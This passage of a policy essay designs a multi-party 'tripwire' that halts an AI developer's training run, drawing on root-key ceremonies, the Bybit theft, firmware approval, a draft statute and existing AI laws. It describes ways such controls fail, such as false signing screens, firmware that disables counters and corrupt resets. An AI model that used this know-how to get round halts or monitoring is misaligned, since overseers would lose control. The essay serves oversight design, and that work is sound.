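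Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. Four of the seven sent their credentials to surrogates in Los Angeles. Everyone in the room worked for the operator or its parent body, ICANN, while the officers watched by video and could interrupt. The group signed nine months of material instead of the usual three so that it would not need to meet again soon. Davies writes that spreading roles around the world to prevent collusion is "basically your worst enemy" in such an emergency.

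The ceremony succeeded, and the operator was open about what it had done. But that day, the outsiders' control depended on watching the insiders. An AI agreement should set out its emergency procedure in advance, and the stand-ins should be as independent as the people they replace.

The officers' control is also limited because their credentials stay in safe deposit boxes at the operator's own sites, and the operator has drilled out the boxes of two officers who resigned. Davies explains that the system mainly guards against secret access, since the operator can replace the key if it detects a break-in. A new key restores security for the internet's root, but this approach would work less well for a tripwire because a new key can't undo the training that followed a false reset. Larkfield's keyholders should therefore keep their shares on their own premises.

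### One false screen

On February 21, 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer but sent about $1.5 billion to North Korean hackers, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. Several employees had to sign the transfer, so a single dishonest employee couldn't have moved the money.

The hackers had obtained the signatures without stealing the signers' keys. They had deceived a developer at Safe{Wallet}, the outside company whose website Bybit used to prepare its transfers, gained access to the company's cloud account, and replaced some of the website's code. The signers' screens then showed the expected destination, while the transaction they were signing sent the money elsewhere.

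Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* reports that the false code probably went in two days earlier and became active only for particular accounts, including Bybit's, so other customers would have noticed nothing. Each signer also had a separate hardware device that could have exposed the change, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on those devices.

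Bybit's quorum would have stopped a thief who had one key, but it gave almost no protection against a false display because every signer relied on the same website. Ten more signers using that website would probably have approved the transfer too.

The Wilson Center suggests delaying large withdrawals, simulating a transaction before signing it, and checking the raw data by a separate route, all of which would suit a reset. Each of Larkfield's keyholders should use their own software to read the request, which should include the training run, the model's hash, the reason for the trip and what Larkfield has changed since. The reset should take effect 48 hours after the third signature, so that a keyholder who discovers a mistake has time to withdraw their signature.

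### Choosing the keyholders

Five keyholders provide much less protection than five independent ones if the same person can pay, command or mislead three of them. Designers should look for shared causes in money, law, software and information. In the earlier calculation, halving the chance of a shared cause to 2.5% would reduce the risk of a corrupt reset from 5.8% to 3.3%, a larger reduction than any increase in the quorum could achieve.

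Larkfield could choose these five:

| Keyholder | Country | Main source of money | Its own evidence about the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor | Home country | Fees from Larkfield | Daily counts and attestation reports |
| The regulator | Home country | Taxes | Its inspectors' visits |
| A foreign government's AI institute | Second country | That country's taxes | Tests it repeats itself |
| A university laboratory | Third country | An endowment | The cloud provider's job and power records |
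| A safety charity | Fourth country | Public donations | Interviews with Larkfield's staff |

Larkfield has no key. It can request and argue for a reset, but its signature would add nothing because it will nearly always want to resume. The cloud provider has no key either, since it already controls the machines that act on the signature. The auditor depends on Larkfield for its fees and checks the monitor's work, so giving it a key would add another shared cause of failure.

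The information column is the easiest to neglect. If all five holders read the same summary from Larkfield before they vote, a false one could mislead them all, just as one website misled Bybit's signers. They can compare notes, but each should first record in the log a provisional view based on its own evidence. They should also use different signing software, preferably from different suppliers.

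Choosing diverse keyholders has drawbacks. Organisations in four countries will take longer to agree, and some may not understand the tests well. A university laboratory might also depend on computing power donated by a developer, which wouldn't show up in a list of its main funders. Keyholders should declare such ties every year, and two organisations that merge should give up one of their keys.

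### Refusals, lost keys and government orders

A keyholder's job is to refuse to sign if it thinks the model is still dangerous, but it may also fail to sign because it is slow or wants something in return. Larkfield's agreement can give each holder five working days to sign or log a reason for refusing. If a holder does neither, a substitute named in advance takes its place. A holder that gives a reason keeps its key, because otherwise a majority could approve anything by replacing the holders who disagreed.

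One or two holders can't demand concessions in return for a reset if the other three are willing to sign it. Three holders can, which is a drawback of letting a majority of the group refuse. Shamir saw the same tradeoff, in which a large enough minority can block an action. To protect against threats to individuals, each organisation should also require two of its own staff to use its share, so that kidnapping or blackmailing one employee isn't enough to get a signature.

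With a quorum of three, the group can lose two shares and still sign. IANA makes the holders of its recovery shares prove once a year that they still have them, and a tripwire needs a similar check. If a share is missing, the other holders should issue a new set while they still have a quorum. If three shares are lost, nobody can sign a reset. At least three of the organisations could then meet, create a new key and publish it in the log two weeks before the cloud provider accepts it. This is safer than leaving a spare copy of the whole key with the provider, which could then reset the tripwire alone.

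Governments can order keyholders to sign and may forbid them to tell anyone, so no country should have three of the five keys. No foreign country should have two either, because two calls halt the training and its government could then interrupt Larkfield's work whenever it liked. The home country has two in this design, but its government could probably stop the training by law anyway.

Spreading the keys across many countries doesn't help much if all the equipment is in one country. The officers who guard the internet's root key come from many countries, but both sites where they can use it are in the United States. Similarly, Larkfield's home government could order the cloud provider to ignore the missing signature and keep the machines on. The foreign keyholders couldn't prevent that, but they might detect it from the power readings if the government let those continue. If the readings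 suddenly stopped, that would also be a warning.

### Who approves new firmware

A firmware update could make the hardware stop counting operations or accept one signature instead of three. Whoever controls updates can therefore switch off the tripwire without any keyholder's approval. This applies to counters, network taps and the off-switches that Petrie proposes.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want an international body, or a group of trusted parties from several countries, to oversee updates to chips that limit their own computing, and they want the designs to be public so that everyone can check them. They expect that firmware-enforced licences could be ready within a year, but rate them as weak against tampering and warn that someone might forge a licence. For finished models, they suggest encrypting the weights and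 requiring several parties to release the key. This would make it harder for one party to publish a model, though the developer could still misuse it internally.

An update should need at least as many signatures as a reset. The approval could work like this:

1. The manufacturer publishes the source code and logs the hash of the finished firmware.
2. Each keyholder builds the firmware from the source on its own computers and checks that the hash matches.
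3. After two weeks for outside experts to look for problems, three of the five keyholders sign.
4. The hardware accepts the update only if the signature is valid and the version number is higher than the current one.

The second step prevents a repeat of Bybit if the build process gives the same result on every computer. The version number stops anyone from reinstalling an old release with a known flaw. Two weeks is too long to leave a serious security hole open, so four signatures could shorten the wait to a day. If four holders aren't available, Larkfield can pause the affected machines until they are.

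Keyholders should also install updates to their own software at different times, so that a bad update reaches only some of them before someone notices. At Bybit, a change to one supplier's website reached every signer without any of them agreeing to it.

Larkfield's existing chips accept any firmware that the chip maker signs, so the keyholders can't block an update. But an attestation report shows which firmware the chip started with, and the monitor can treat any version without three signatures as a trip.

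The daily approval can now work without giving anyone sole control. The monitor's computer sends it automatically with the latest signed head of the log. The cloud provider cuts off access if two approvals in a row fail to arrive, or if the log contains a trip without a later reset signed by three keyholders. A monitor that withholds its approvals can stop the training only until three keyholders overrule it. But the provider has agreed to all this in a contract, which it could break or agree with Larkfield to end.

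## Writing automatic consequences into law

Unlike a contract, a law would bind Larkfield and its cloud provider without their consent. The kind of law that suits a tripwire is a statutory automatic trigger, under which a specified fact brings about a specified consequence unless someone with authority stops it. Lawmakers, regulators and diplomats have written such triggers for budget deficits, failing banks, falling stock markets and Iran's nuclear programme. The automatic step has usually worked, and most failures have come from other parts of the arrangements.

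### Seven drafting choices

The triggering fact should be something an outsider can look up, such as a score in a log, but a number in a statute can go out of date. The first US stock-market circuit breakers date from 1988. They halted all share trading for an hour if the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, according to the SEC, the US markets regulator. That was about 12% of the index at the time. When a breaker first tripped, in October 1997, the exchanges had raised this limit to 350 points, but the index had risen so far that this was less than 5%. They soon switched to percentages. An AI law can refer to the trip level that the developer registered before the training run, and let the regulator cap the levels that developers may register.

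The law also has to say who determines whether the triggering fact has occurred, and that shouldn't be the party who would suffer the consequence. Under the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, a 1985 US budget law, an office serving the president and another serving Congress each estimated the federal deficit. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, then reviewed both estimates and reported the spending cuts that the law required (*Bowsher v. Synar*, U.S. Supreme Court, 1986). Having two separate estimates makes a false one easier to notice.

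A law can require an official to act or only allow it. A regulator that "may" order a halt can always find a reason to wait, as the Swiss regulator did with Credit Suisse. Gramm-Rudman-Hollings required the president to order the reported cuts and did not let him "modify or recalculate" the figures. A law can go further and place the duty directly on the companies, so that no official has to order anything.

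How easily someone can block a consequence depends largely on what happens if officials do nothing. A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so one permanent member can normally stop new sanctions. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, reversed this. It allowed any country in the deal to notify the Council of a serious breach (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the old sanctions off, or they would return. A permanent member that wanted them back could veto that resolution. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a reverse veto.

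If no party has a veto, the drafter can choose how large a majority an override needs. Suppose ten countries vote on a fine and a decision requires seven votes. Four countries can block the fine if it needs approval, but seven must vote against it if it passes by default.

A halt shouldn't expire on its own, because the developer could then wait it out. The law behind it may need an expiry date because its thresholds will become outdated, but the drafter then has to decide what happens to any halt in progress on that date. Resolution 2231 was due to lapse after ten years, and one paragraph specified that the lapse would not cancel sanctions that had already been reimposed.

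Finally, drafters have to choose what courts may review, how quickly, and whether the halt continues during the review. Gramm-Rudman-Hollings allowed appeals to go straight from a three-judge court to the Supreme Court, which ruled less than seven months after the president signed the law. That is quick for a constitutional case, but a developer could finish a training run in that time.

### A clause for Larkfield

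Larkfield's home country could turn the last stage of the agreement, the halt, into law like this:

> (1) If the log shows that a covered model has reached its registered trip level in an inspector's test, or that no inspector has reported a result within 14 days of a trip, the developer shall stop training the model within six hours, and the cloud provider shall stop supplying computing power for that training.
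>
> (2) Subsection (1) takes effect without a decision by the regulator.
>
> (3) The halt ends 48 hours after three of the five keyholders sign a reset, unless the regulator publishes reasons for refusing the reset within those 48 hours.
>
> (4) Four keyholders may suspend the halt once, for up to 72 hours, for purposes they publish in advance.
>
> (5) A court may end the halt only if the log entry is false, the inspector departed from the registered test, or the regulator had no lawful reason to refuse a reset. The court shall rule within ten days of an application, and the halt continues until it rules.
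>
> (6) This section expires after five years, but a halt already in force continues.

| Phrase | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| "If the log shows" | Anyone with access can check the fact, and nobody has to judge how dangerous the model is |
| "a covered model" | The law would define this by training compute, so that small developers know they are exempt |
| "registered trip level" | Larkfield can't raise the level during the run |
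| "in an inspector's test" | A false alarm in Larkfield's own tests leads only to an inspection |
| "14 days have passed" | Larkfield gains nothing by keeping the inspectors out |
| "the developer shall … and the cloud provider shall" | If one company disobeys, the other still has to stop the run |
| "within six hours" | Engineers have time to save their work and shut down safely |
| "without a decision by the regulator" | A regulator that is slow or under political pressure can't prevent a halt by doing nothing |
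| "three of the five keyholders" | Neither Larkfield nor any single overseer can restart the run |
| "unless the regulator publishes reasons" | A public official can refuse a reset, but only quickly and openly |
| "stay the halt once" | The keyholders can respond if the rule misfires, but can't keep suspending it |
| "only if the log entry is false" | The court checks the facts and the procedure without deciding afresh whether the model is safe |
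| "the halt continues until it does" | Larkfield can't restart training just by suing |
| "a halt already in force continues" | Larkfield can't wait for the law to lapse |

A full law would also need penalties large enough that neither company would rather pay them than stop.

Unlike Larkfield's private agreement, the clause lets the regulator refuse a reset that three keyholders have signed, and it leaves out the right of any two keyholders to call an immediate halt. Both changes are due to constitutional law, assuming Larkfield is an American company.

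### Limits in the US Constitution

American courts have long accepted laws whose effect depends on an official finding a fact. The Tariff Act of 1890 exempted sugar, coffee and a few other goods from duty, but required the president to suspend the exemption for any exporting country whose duties on American products he found unequal and unreasonable. Rates that Congress had already fixed then applied. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Field v. Clark* (1892), reasoning that Congress had made the rule and the president only established when it applied. A law that requires a halt at a stated test score fits the same pattern.

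In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court went further and let the president set new tariff rates that would equalise production costs at home and abroad. Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power* explains that Congress may delegate such decisions if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. 1935 is the only year in which the Court has struck down federal laws for lacking one. The Court would probably uphold a law requiring the regulator to set trip levels low enough to prevent attacks on power grids, though more exact instructions would be safer.

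Congress has less freedom in choosing who finds the facts. In *Bowsher v. Synar*, the Supreme Court struck down the Comptroller General's role in Gramm-Rudman-Hollings because Congress could remove that official for causes as broad as "inefficiency". The Court held that judging the facts and interpreting the statute is executing the law, which Congress can't do itself or through an official it controls. It rejected the argument from the law's defenders that the job was mechanical. Justice White, dissenting, thought Congress was very unlikely to use its removal power. The majority answered that an official whom Congress can dismiss has a reason to please it even if Congress never uses that power.

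Congress's audit office therefore can't decide whether an AI model has set off the tripwire, but an executive agency can. *Bowsher* doesn't settle how far Congress may protect the head of that agency from being fired by the president. Congress also can't let one of its houses or committees override the agency's decision. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court held that Congress must pass a new law to reverse a decision it has delegated.

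Congress had expected a legal challenge to Gramm-Rudman-Hollings and included a fallback. If the courts struck down the Comptroller General's role, a joint committee would put the cuts into a resolution, which both houses had to pass and the president had to sign. The fallback was lawful but not automatic, because no cuts would happen unless Congress and the president acted. GAO's *The Supreme Court's Ruling in Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), a comment from Congress's audit office, noted that Congress was already considering replacements. In 1987 Congress gave the trigger to the president's budget office. An AI law should name a second fact-finder as its fallback, so that a halt still follows if a court disqualifies the first.

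Larkfield's keyholders raise a different problem because they are a charity, a university and a foreign institute, not US officials. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court rejected a law that let some coal producers set terms for the rest. But in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld, by six votes to three, a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company prepares financial projections for a federal agency. The agency can reject the projections, but they count as approved if it does nothing for 14 days. Subsection (3) uses a similar arrangement for resets. The right of any two keyholders to call a halt is safer in the contract, where Larkfield has agreed to it. A court might still object that private bodies can prolong a legal halt by refusing to sign, which leaves that part of the clause uncertain.

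Due process, the right to a fair procedure before the government takes away liberty or property, often requires a hearing first. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the private loss, the risk of a mistake and the public interest. When the danger is urgent, the hearing can come afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed officials to shut down dangerous mines immediately. The law in that case gave owners who asked for temporary relief an answer within five days. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court accepted that a suspended bank officer might wait up to 90 days for a decision, partly because an independent grand jury had already indicted him.

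A halt on Larkfield can therefore probably come before a hearing, as long as the finding is independent and the hearing follows soon. The inspector's test helps make the finding independent. Subsection (5)'s ten-day limit for the hearing falls between the periods in the two cases.

### Signals that worked and signals that came late

The US stock-market circuit breakers have the best record of any trigger discussed here. They now trip when the S&P 500 index falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close. Either of the first two levels stops trading for 15 minutes, and the third closes the market for the day. A company calculates the index every second, a shared data system compares it with the trip levels, and the exchanges halt trading without a human decision.

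During the pandemic sell-off of March 2020, the 7% breaker tripped four times: at 9:34 a.m. on March 9, at 9:35 a.m. on March 12, one second after the market opened on March 16, and at 12:56 p.m. on March 18. Trading in more than 9,000 securities stopped promptly each time, according to the exchanges' own review, the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

The slowest part relied on people. Staff at CME, the Chicago futures exchange, halted related contracts by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. They were about a minute late each time, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts during these delays. Options exchanges also had to cancel about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts.

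The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, was similarly favourable. Both findings come from the industry that runs the breakers, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without them. There is much stronger evidence that the mechanism did what the rules required. Practice probably helped, since every exchange had to join at least two of the four tests the data system held each year. The review also found that the mechanism depended on one company's calculation of the index, and recommended that a separate organisation calculate it too. Larkfield's inspectors need a similar backup for their test.

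US bank regulators also had a legal duty to act, but the signal that triggered it was slow. In 1991, after the savings bank failures of the 1980s, Congress required regulators to take "prompt corrective action" as a bank's capital, its cushion against losses, runs down. At the lowest level, when tangible equity is 2% of assets or less, regulators have 90 days to close the bank or to document, with the deposit insurer's agreement, why another course would be better.

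Between 2008 and 2011, 414 US banks failed. By the end of 2009 the deposit insurance fund had a deficit of $20.9 billion. In 2011 Congress's audit office found that every bank that had undergone the procedure because it lacked capital, and then failed, had cost the fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as the losses from failed banks that had not undergone the procedure.

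Regulators mostly did what the law required, but the capital figure fell too late, because a bank's books can show a loan at full value long after the borrower is in trouble. The figure could also be manipulated. In 2008, according to the Treasury's inspector general, a federal regulator let IndyMac, a large California lender, backdate to March $18 million that it received in May, which kept it in the top capital category. IndyMac failed in July. A legal duty to halt training would be just as weak if the tests came too rarely, or if someone could backdate the results.

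### Who can call it off

China's stock-market circuit breaker took effect at the start of January 2016. It stopped trading for 15 minutes when the main share index moved 5% and for the rest of the day at 7%, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. It closed the market on January 4 and again on January 7. Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* reports that on January 7 trading first stopped at around 9:42 and the market closed at about 10:00. After the 15-minute pause, traders had only about three minutes before the market closed.

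The securities regulator suspended the breaker that night. Its spokesman said the "negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect", as Lee and Shen (2016) reported in *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*. One explanation is that the first halt encouraged people to sell before the second, which was only two percentage points away, compared with six points between the first two US levels. Economists disagree about whether traders behaved this way.

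The measurement and the halt both worked as written until the regulator overrode them by suspending the breaker. That may well have been the right decision, but a regulator with this power could also cancel a good rule overnight, and an AI developer would have a strong incentive to ask for that.

The European Union made its deficit fines much harder to vote down, but the European Commission, which proposes the fines, then cancelled them. EU countries are supposed to keep their budget deficits within 3% of GDP. After finance ministers declined to act against France and Germany in 2003, a 2011 reform made fines pass by default. If a euro country failed to correct its deficit, the Commission would recommend a fine, normally 0.2% of GDP, which would pass unless a qualified majority of ministers (a large majority weighted by population) rejected it within ten days.

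In July 2016 the ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits, which in 2015 were 5.1% and 4.4% of GDP. The normal fines would have been about €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal. Both governments asked for leniency, and the Commission recommended fines of zero, citing their reforms and difficult economic conditions. The ministers did not overturn that recommendation.

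The reversed vote protects any Commission recommendation, so it protected the cancellation as firmly as it would have protected a fine. The Commission had a reasonable argument for cancelling, since fining a government for overspending adds to its deficit. But if a trigger is to be automatic, the law itself should set the consequence and require a vote to reduce it. Larkfield's clause does this, because a halt doesn't depend on anyone proposing it.

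### A valid trigger that others ignore

France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Security Council on August 28, 2025 that Iran was in serious breach of the nuclear deal. On September 19, a South Korean draft resolution to keep UN sanctions off won only four of the nine votes it needed (Mishra, *UN sanctions on Iran set to return after Security Council vote*, 2025). A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also won four votes, with nine against (Scoop, *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions*, 2025). Because neither resolution passed, the sanctions returned by default at the end of September 27, Greenwich time, without anyone needing to use a veto.

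Russia, China and Iran denied that the sanctions had returned. They argued that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and skipped its dispute procedure, so their notification was void. In their view, Resolution 2231 expired on October 18 and ended the sanctions for good.

The procedure, as Sedehi describes it, allows 15 days for talks in a joint commission, 15 for foreign ministers, 15 for an advisory board and 5 for the commission to consider the board's opinion. The Europeans had started it in 2020, but the commission never met. Resolution 2231 only "encourages" countries to use the procedure, which supports the European side, but the full deal is attached to the resolution, which gives the other side an argument. A drafter can avoid this dispute by stating whether any earlier steps are compulsory. Each compulsory step needs a deadline after which the process moves on, because otherwise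 a party can block the trigger by not attending.

The sanctions have been much weaker in practice than on paper. The committee that oversees them works by consensus, so Russia or China can stop it from acting on violations. The Council had also revived a panel of experts to report on violations, but the members proposed by the UN Secretary-General were never approved. On September 17, 2026, the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven of the fifteen members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the extension (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). The vetoes ended the mandate for independent monitoring (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). The sanctions are still formally in force, and individual countries can apply them.

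The fact-finding and the override rule both worked, at least in the view of the countries that recognise the sanctions, but compliance failed. The drafters had reversed the vote for the sanctions but not for the people who monitor them. Larkfield's law therefore needs another sentence that keeps each inspector and keyholder in post and funded until a successor takes over. Otherwise someone who couldn't cancel the halt could wait for the inspectors' terms to run out.

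Iran had also warned in 2015 that it would stop honouring the deal if the sanctions returned. A consequence that gives the overseen party a reason to shut out inspectors can cut off the signal that triggers it. Under the clause, Larkfield has some reason to cooperate even during a halt, because the keyholders are unlikely to sign a reset without fresh evidence.

### When the rule misfires

An automatic rule will apply to some cases that its drafters never imagined. A bug in a widely used test might halt every large AI developer in the country at the same time. A halt could also prevent engineers from finishing the retraining that would fix a flaw that a test had found. A sensible official would make an exception in either case, which is the main argument for leaving the decision to officials.

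Drafters can write exceptions for the cases they foresee. The US stock-market circuit breakers do not halt trading for a 7% or 13% fall after 3:25 p.m., close to the end of the trading day. After March 2020 the exchanges considered adding another exception, because three of that month's four halts had come within six minutes of the opening. They decided against it after looking at how well trading had restarted.

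For unforeseen cases, the law can allow a stay, a temporary suspension of the consequence. The stay in subsection (4) lasts at most 72 hours, or about 3% of a 90-day training run, which limits the damage if the keyholders are wrong. They must publish its purposes first, so outsiders can object and Larkfield can't use a stay granted for repairs to continue ordinary training. A stay requires four keyholders, one more than a reset, because it starts immediately and leaves no time to catch a mistake. If four can't agree that the rule has misfired, the halt continues and Larkfield loses some time.

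Three days may be too short to fix a faulty test. Larkfield could then ask the court to end the halt, or the keyholders could sign a reset. Both are slower than an official's phone call, but the delay is reasonable if a wrong decision to continue could do irreversible harm.

A legislature can always amend or repeal a statute. Congress relaxed the deficit targets in Gramm-Rudman-Hollings in 1987 and replaced the whole approach in 1990. It could switch off an AI tripwire the same way, but only with public votes in both houses and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

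## What current AI laws and agreements trigger

No AI law in force works like Larkfield's clause. Most existing laws set a deadline for a report or require an audit, and most American proposals would let an official order a halt. None of these laws or proposals would stop training automatically when a measurement reaches a set level, although two proposals would keep a model off the market until its developer has met a condition.

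The provisions fall into four kinds. Reporting deadlines require the developer to tell an authority about an event within a set time. Inspection and audit duties require someone to test the model or check the developer. Discretionary powers let an official or a court order a halt. Automatic halts take effect without an order, so they are the only kind that still stops a dangerous model when officials do nothing.

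| Provision | Triggering event | Who decides it has happened | Consequence | Who can stop or delay it | In force | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, compute rule | Training uses more than 10²⁵ operations | The developer or the European Commission | Duties to test the model and reduce its risks | The Commission, if it accepts that the model is an exception | August 2, 2025 | Inspect or audit |
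| EU AI Act, incidents | A serious incident | The developer | A report "without undue delay" | The developer, by not recognising the incident | August 2, 2025 | Clock |
| EU AI Act, withdrawal | Serious concern about a model | The Commission | The developer must restrict or withdraw the model | The Commission or the EU's courts | August 2, 2026 | Power to halt |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The developer | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | The developer, by not recognising the incident | January 1, 2026 | Clock |
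| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | The developer | A report within 72 hours | The developer, in the same way | January 1, 2027 | Clock |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A year passes | Nobody needs to | An independent audit | The developer, by obstructing the auditor | January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | Inspect or audit |
| White House accord | Two dates arrive | Nobody needs to | Companies hire auditors and set internal standards | Any company, by not complying | Voluntary | Inspect or audit |
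| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A serious and immediate danger | The Commerce Secretary | An order to halt | The Secretary | Not law | Power to halt |
| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | The regulator | Release waits for approval | The regulator, by approving | Not law | Automatic, for release only |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | An imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary | A suspension of up to 45 or 90 days | The Secretary or a federal court | Not law | Power to halt |
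| Anthropic's draft | An imminent risk of large-scale harm | A federal court | An order blocking release or use | The Commerce Department or the court | Not law | Power to halt |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain emergencies | The Department of Homeland Security | A shutdown order | The department | Not law | Power to halt |
| S. 2938 | A developer doesn't comply with federal testing | The testing programme | Release becomes illegal | The programme, by accepting the developer's cooperation | Not law | Automatic, for release only |
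| California's November report | An emergency | The state | An immediate shutdown order | The state | Not law | Power to halt |

### Laws in force

The compute rule in the EU AI Act comes closest to a working tripwire. Once training passes 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission. Nobody has to show that the model is dangerous before the duties begin. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument and can also move the threshold up or down as methods improve. Crossing the threshold triggers testing and reporting duties, but training can continue.

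The Act also contains the only halting power in the table that is already law. The Commission can demand that developers restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine developers that refuse. This power applies to the European market, so a developer could stop selling the model there and keep training it.

The dates in the table are from the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, but these were mainly meant to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. The Act sets no fixed number of days for incident reports. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

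California's SB 53 was the first of the three state laws. It sets two reporting deadlines, one of 15 days and one of 24 hours, according to an analysis by the state's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. In its analysis of an earlier version, the committee points out that the bill doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required this.

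New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

If Larkfield were in California and its model scored 50% on the hacking test, SB 53 would not require an incident report, because a test score isn't an incident. The state might learn of the score from Larkfield's next summary of its internal risks, but the training run could be over by then.

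There is a good argument for starting with reports. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) warn that acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and they want California to strengthen its evaluations and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. On this view, a reporting deadline is a first step towards a tripwire, because nobody can choose a sensible trip level without knowing how often things go wrong.

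### The White House accord

In September 2026, AI chief executives signed an accord with President Trump, who has called it "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord had four commitments and no dates. In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on dates with the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

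Each company has pledged to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, then go a year without an audit.

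The task force also warned companies in October that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and it plans a system for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other problems early. The warning may well make companies report sooner, but it sets no deadline that an outsider could check.

The government has more leverage over these companies than the accord suggests. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system for new models, under a framework that the administration had not published by mid-October. People outside the government and the companies did not know which models it covered. If the framework is secret, they cannot tell whether a model has triggered it or whether an official has quietly made an exception.

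### Proposals in Congress and California

Three bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the bills and consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

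The draft would also let Commerce's AI testing centre limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities. Such a limit could make a good trip level, because the regulator would set it and the developer would know it in advance. To make it a tripwire, the law would also have to specify in advance what happens when a developer exceeds it, because under the current draft a halt depends on the Secretary. The Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem.

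The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, requires approval before a developer can release an advanced model. This reverses the usual default, so the model stays off the market if the regulator does nothing. But every covered model has to wait, dangerous or not, and the regulator can end the wait by approving it. The requirement also applies only to release, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without approval.

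S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would ban developers from releasing a model if they don't comply with a federal testing programme. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Releasing a model without complying would cost at least $1 million a day. Because the ban depends on the developer's cooperation rather than the model's test results, a cooperative developer with a dangerous model might not trigger it.

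The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representative Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. It would generally cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems built with more than $100 million of computing power. Defying a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day, according to his *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. The duty to maintain the technical means to shut a model down may be the more useful part of the bill, since OpenAI's own kill switch reportedly failed in 2026.

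California may add a similar duty. A state report released in November recommends that companies develop verified shutdown procedures for their models and that the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also proposes a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations would build on two recently signed laws about outside auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. A separate proposed ballot measure would create an independent commission to regulate frontier AI companies, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office.

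### Testing SB 53's incident report

SB 53's incident report partly passes the single-party test because California can learn of an incident in more than one way. If a developer doesn't report an incident, a member of the public can report it to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. The law also protects employees who report certain risks, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the public can't report what it doesn't see, and few outsiders see anything of a model still in training.

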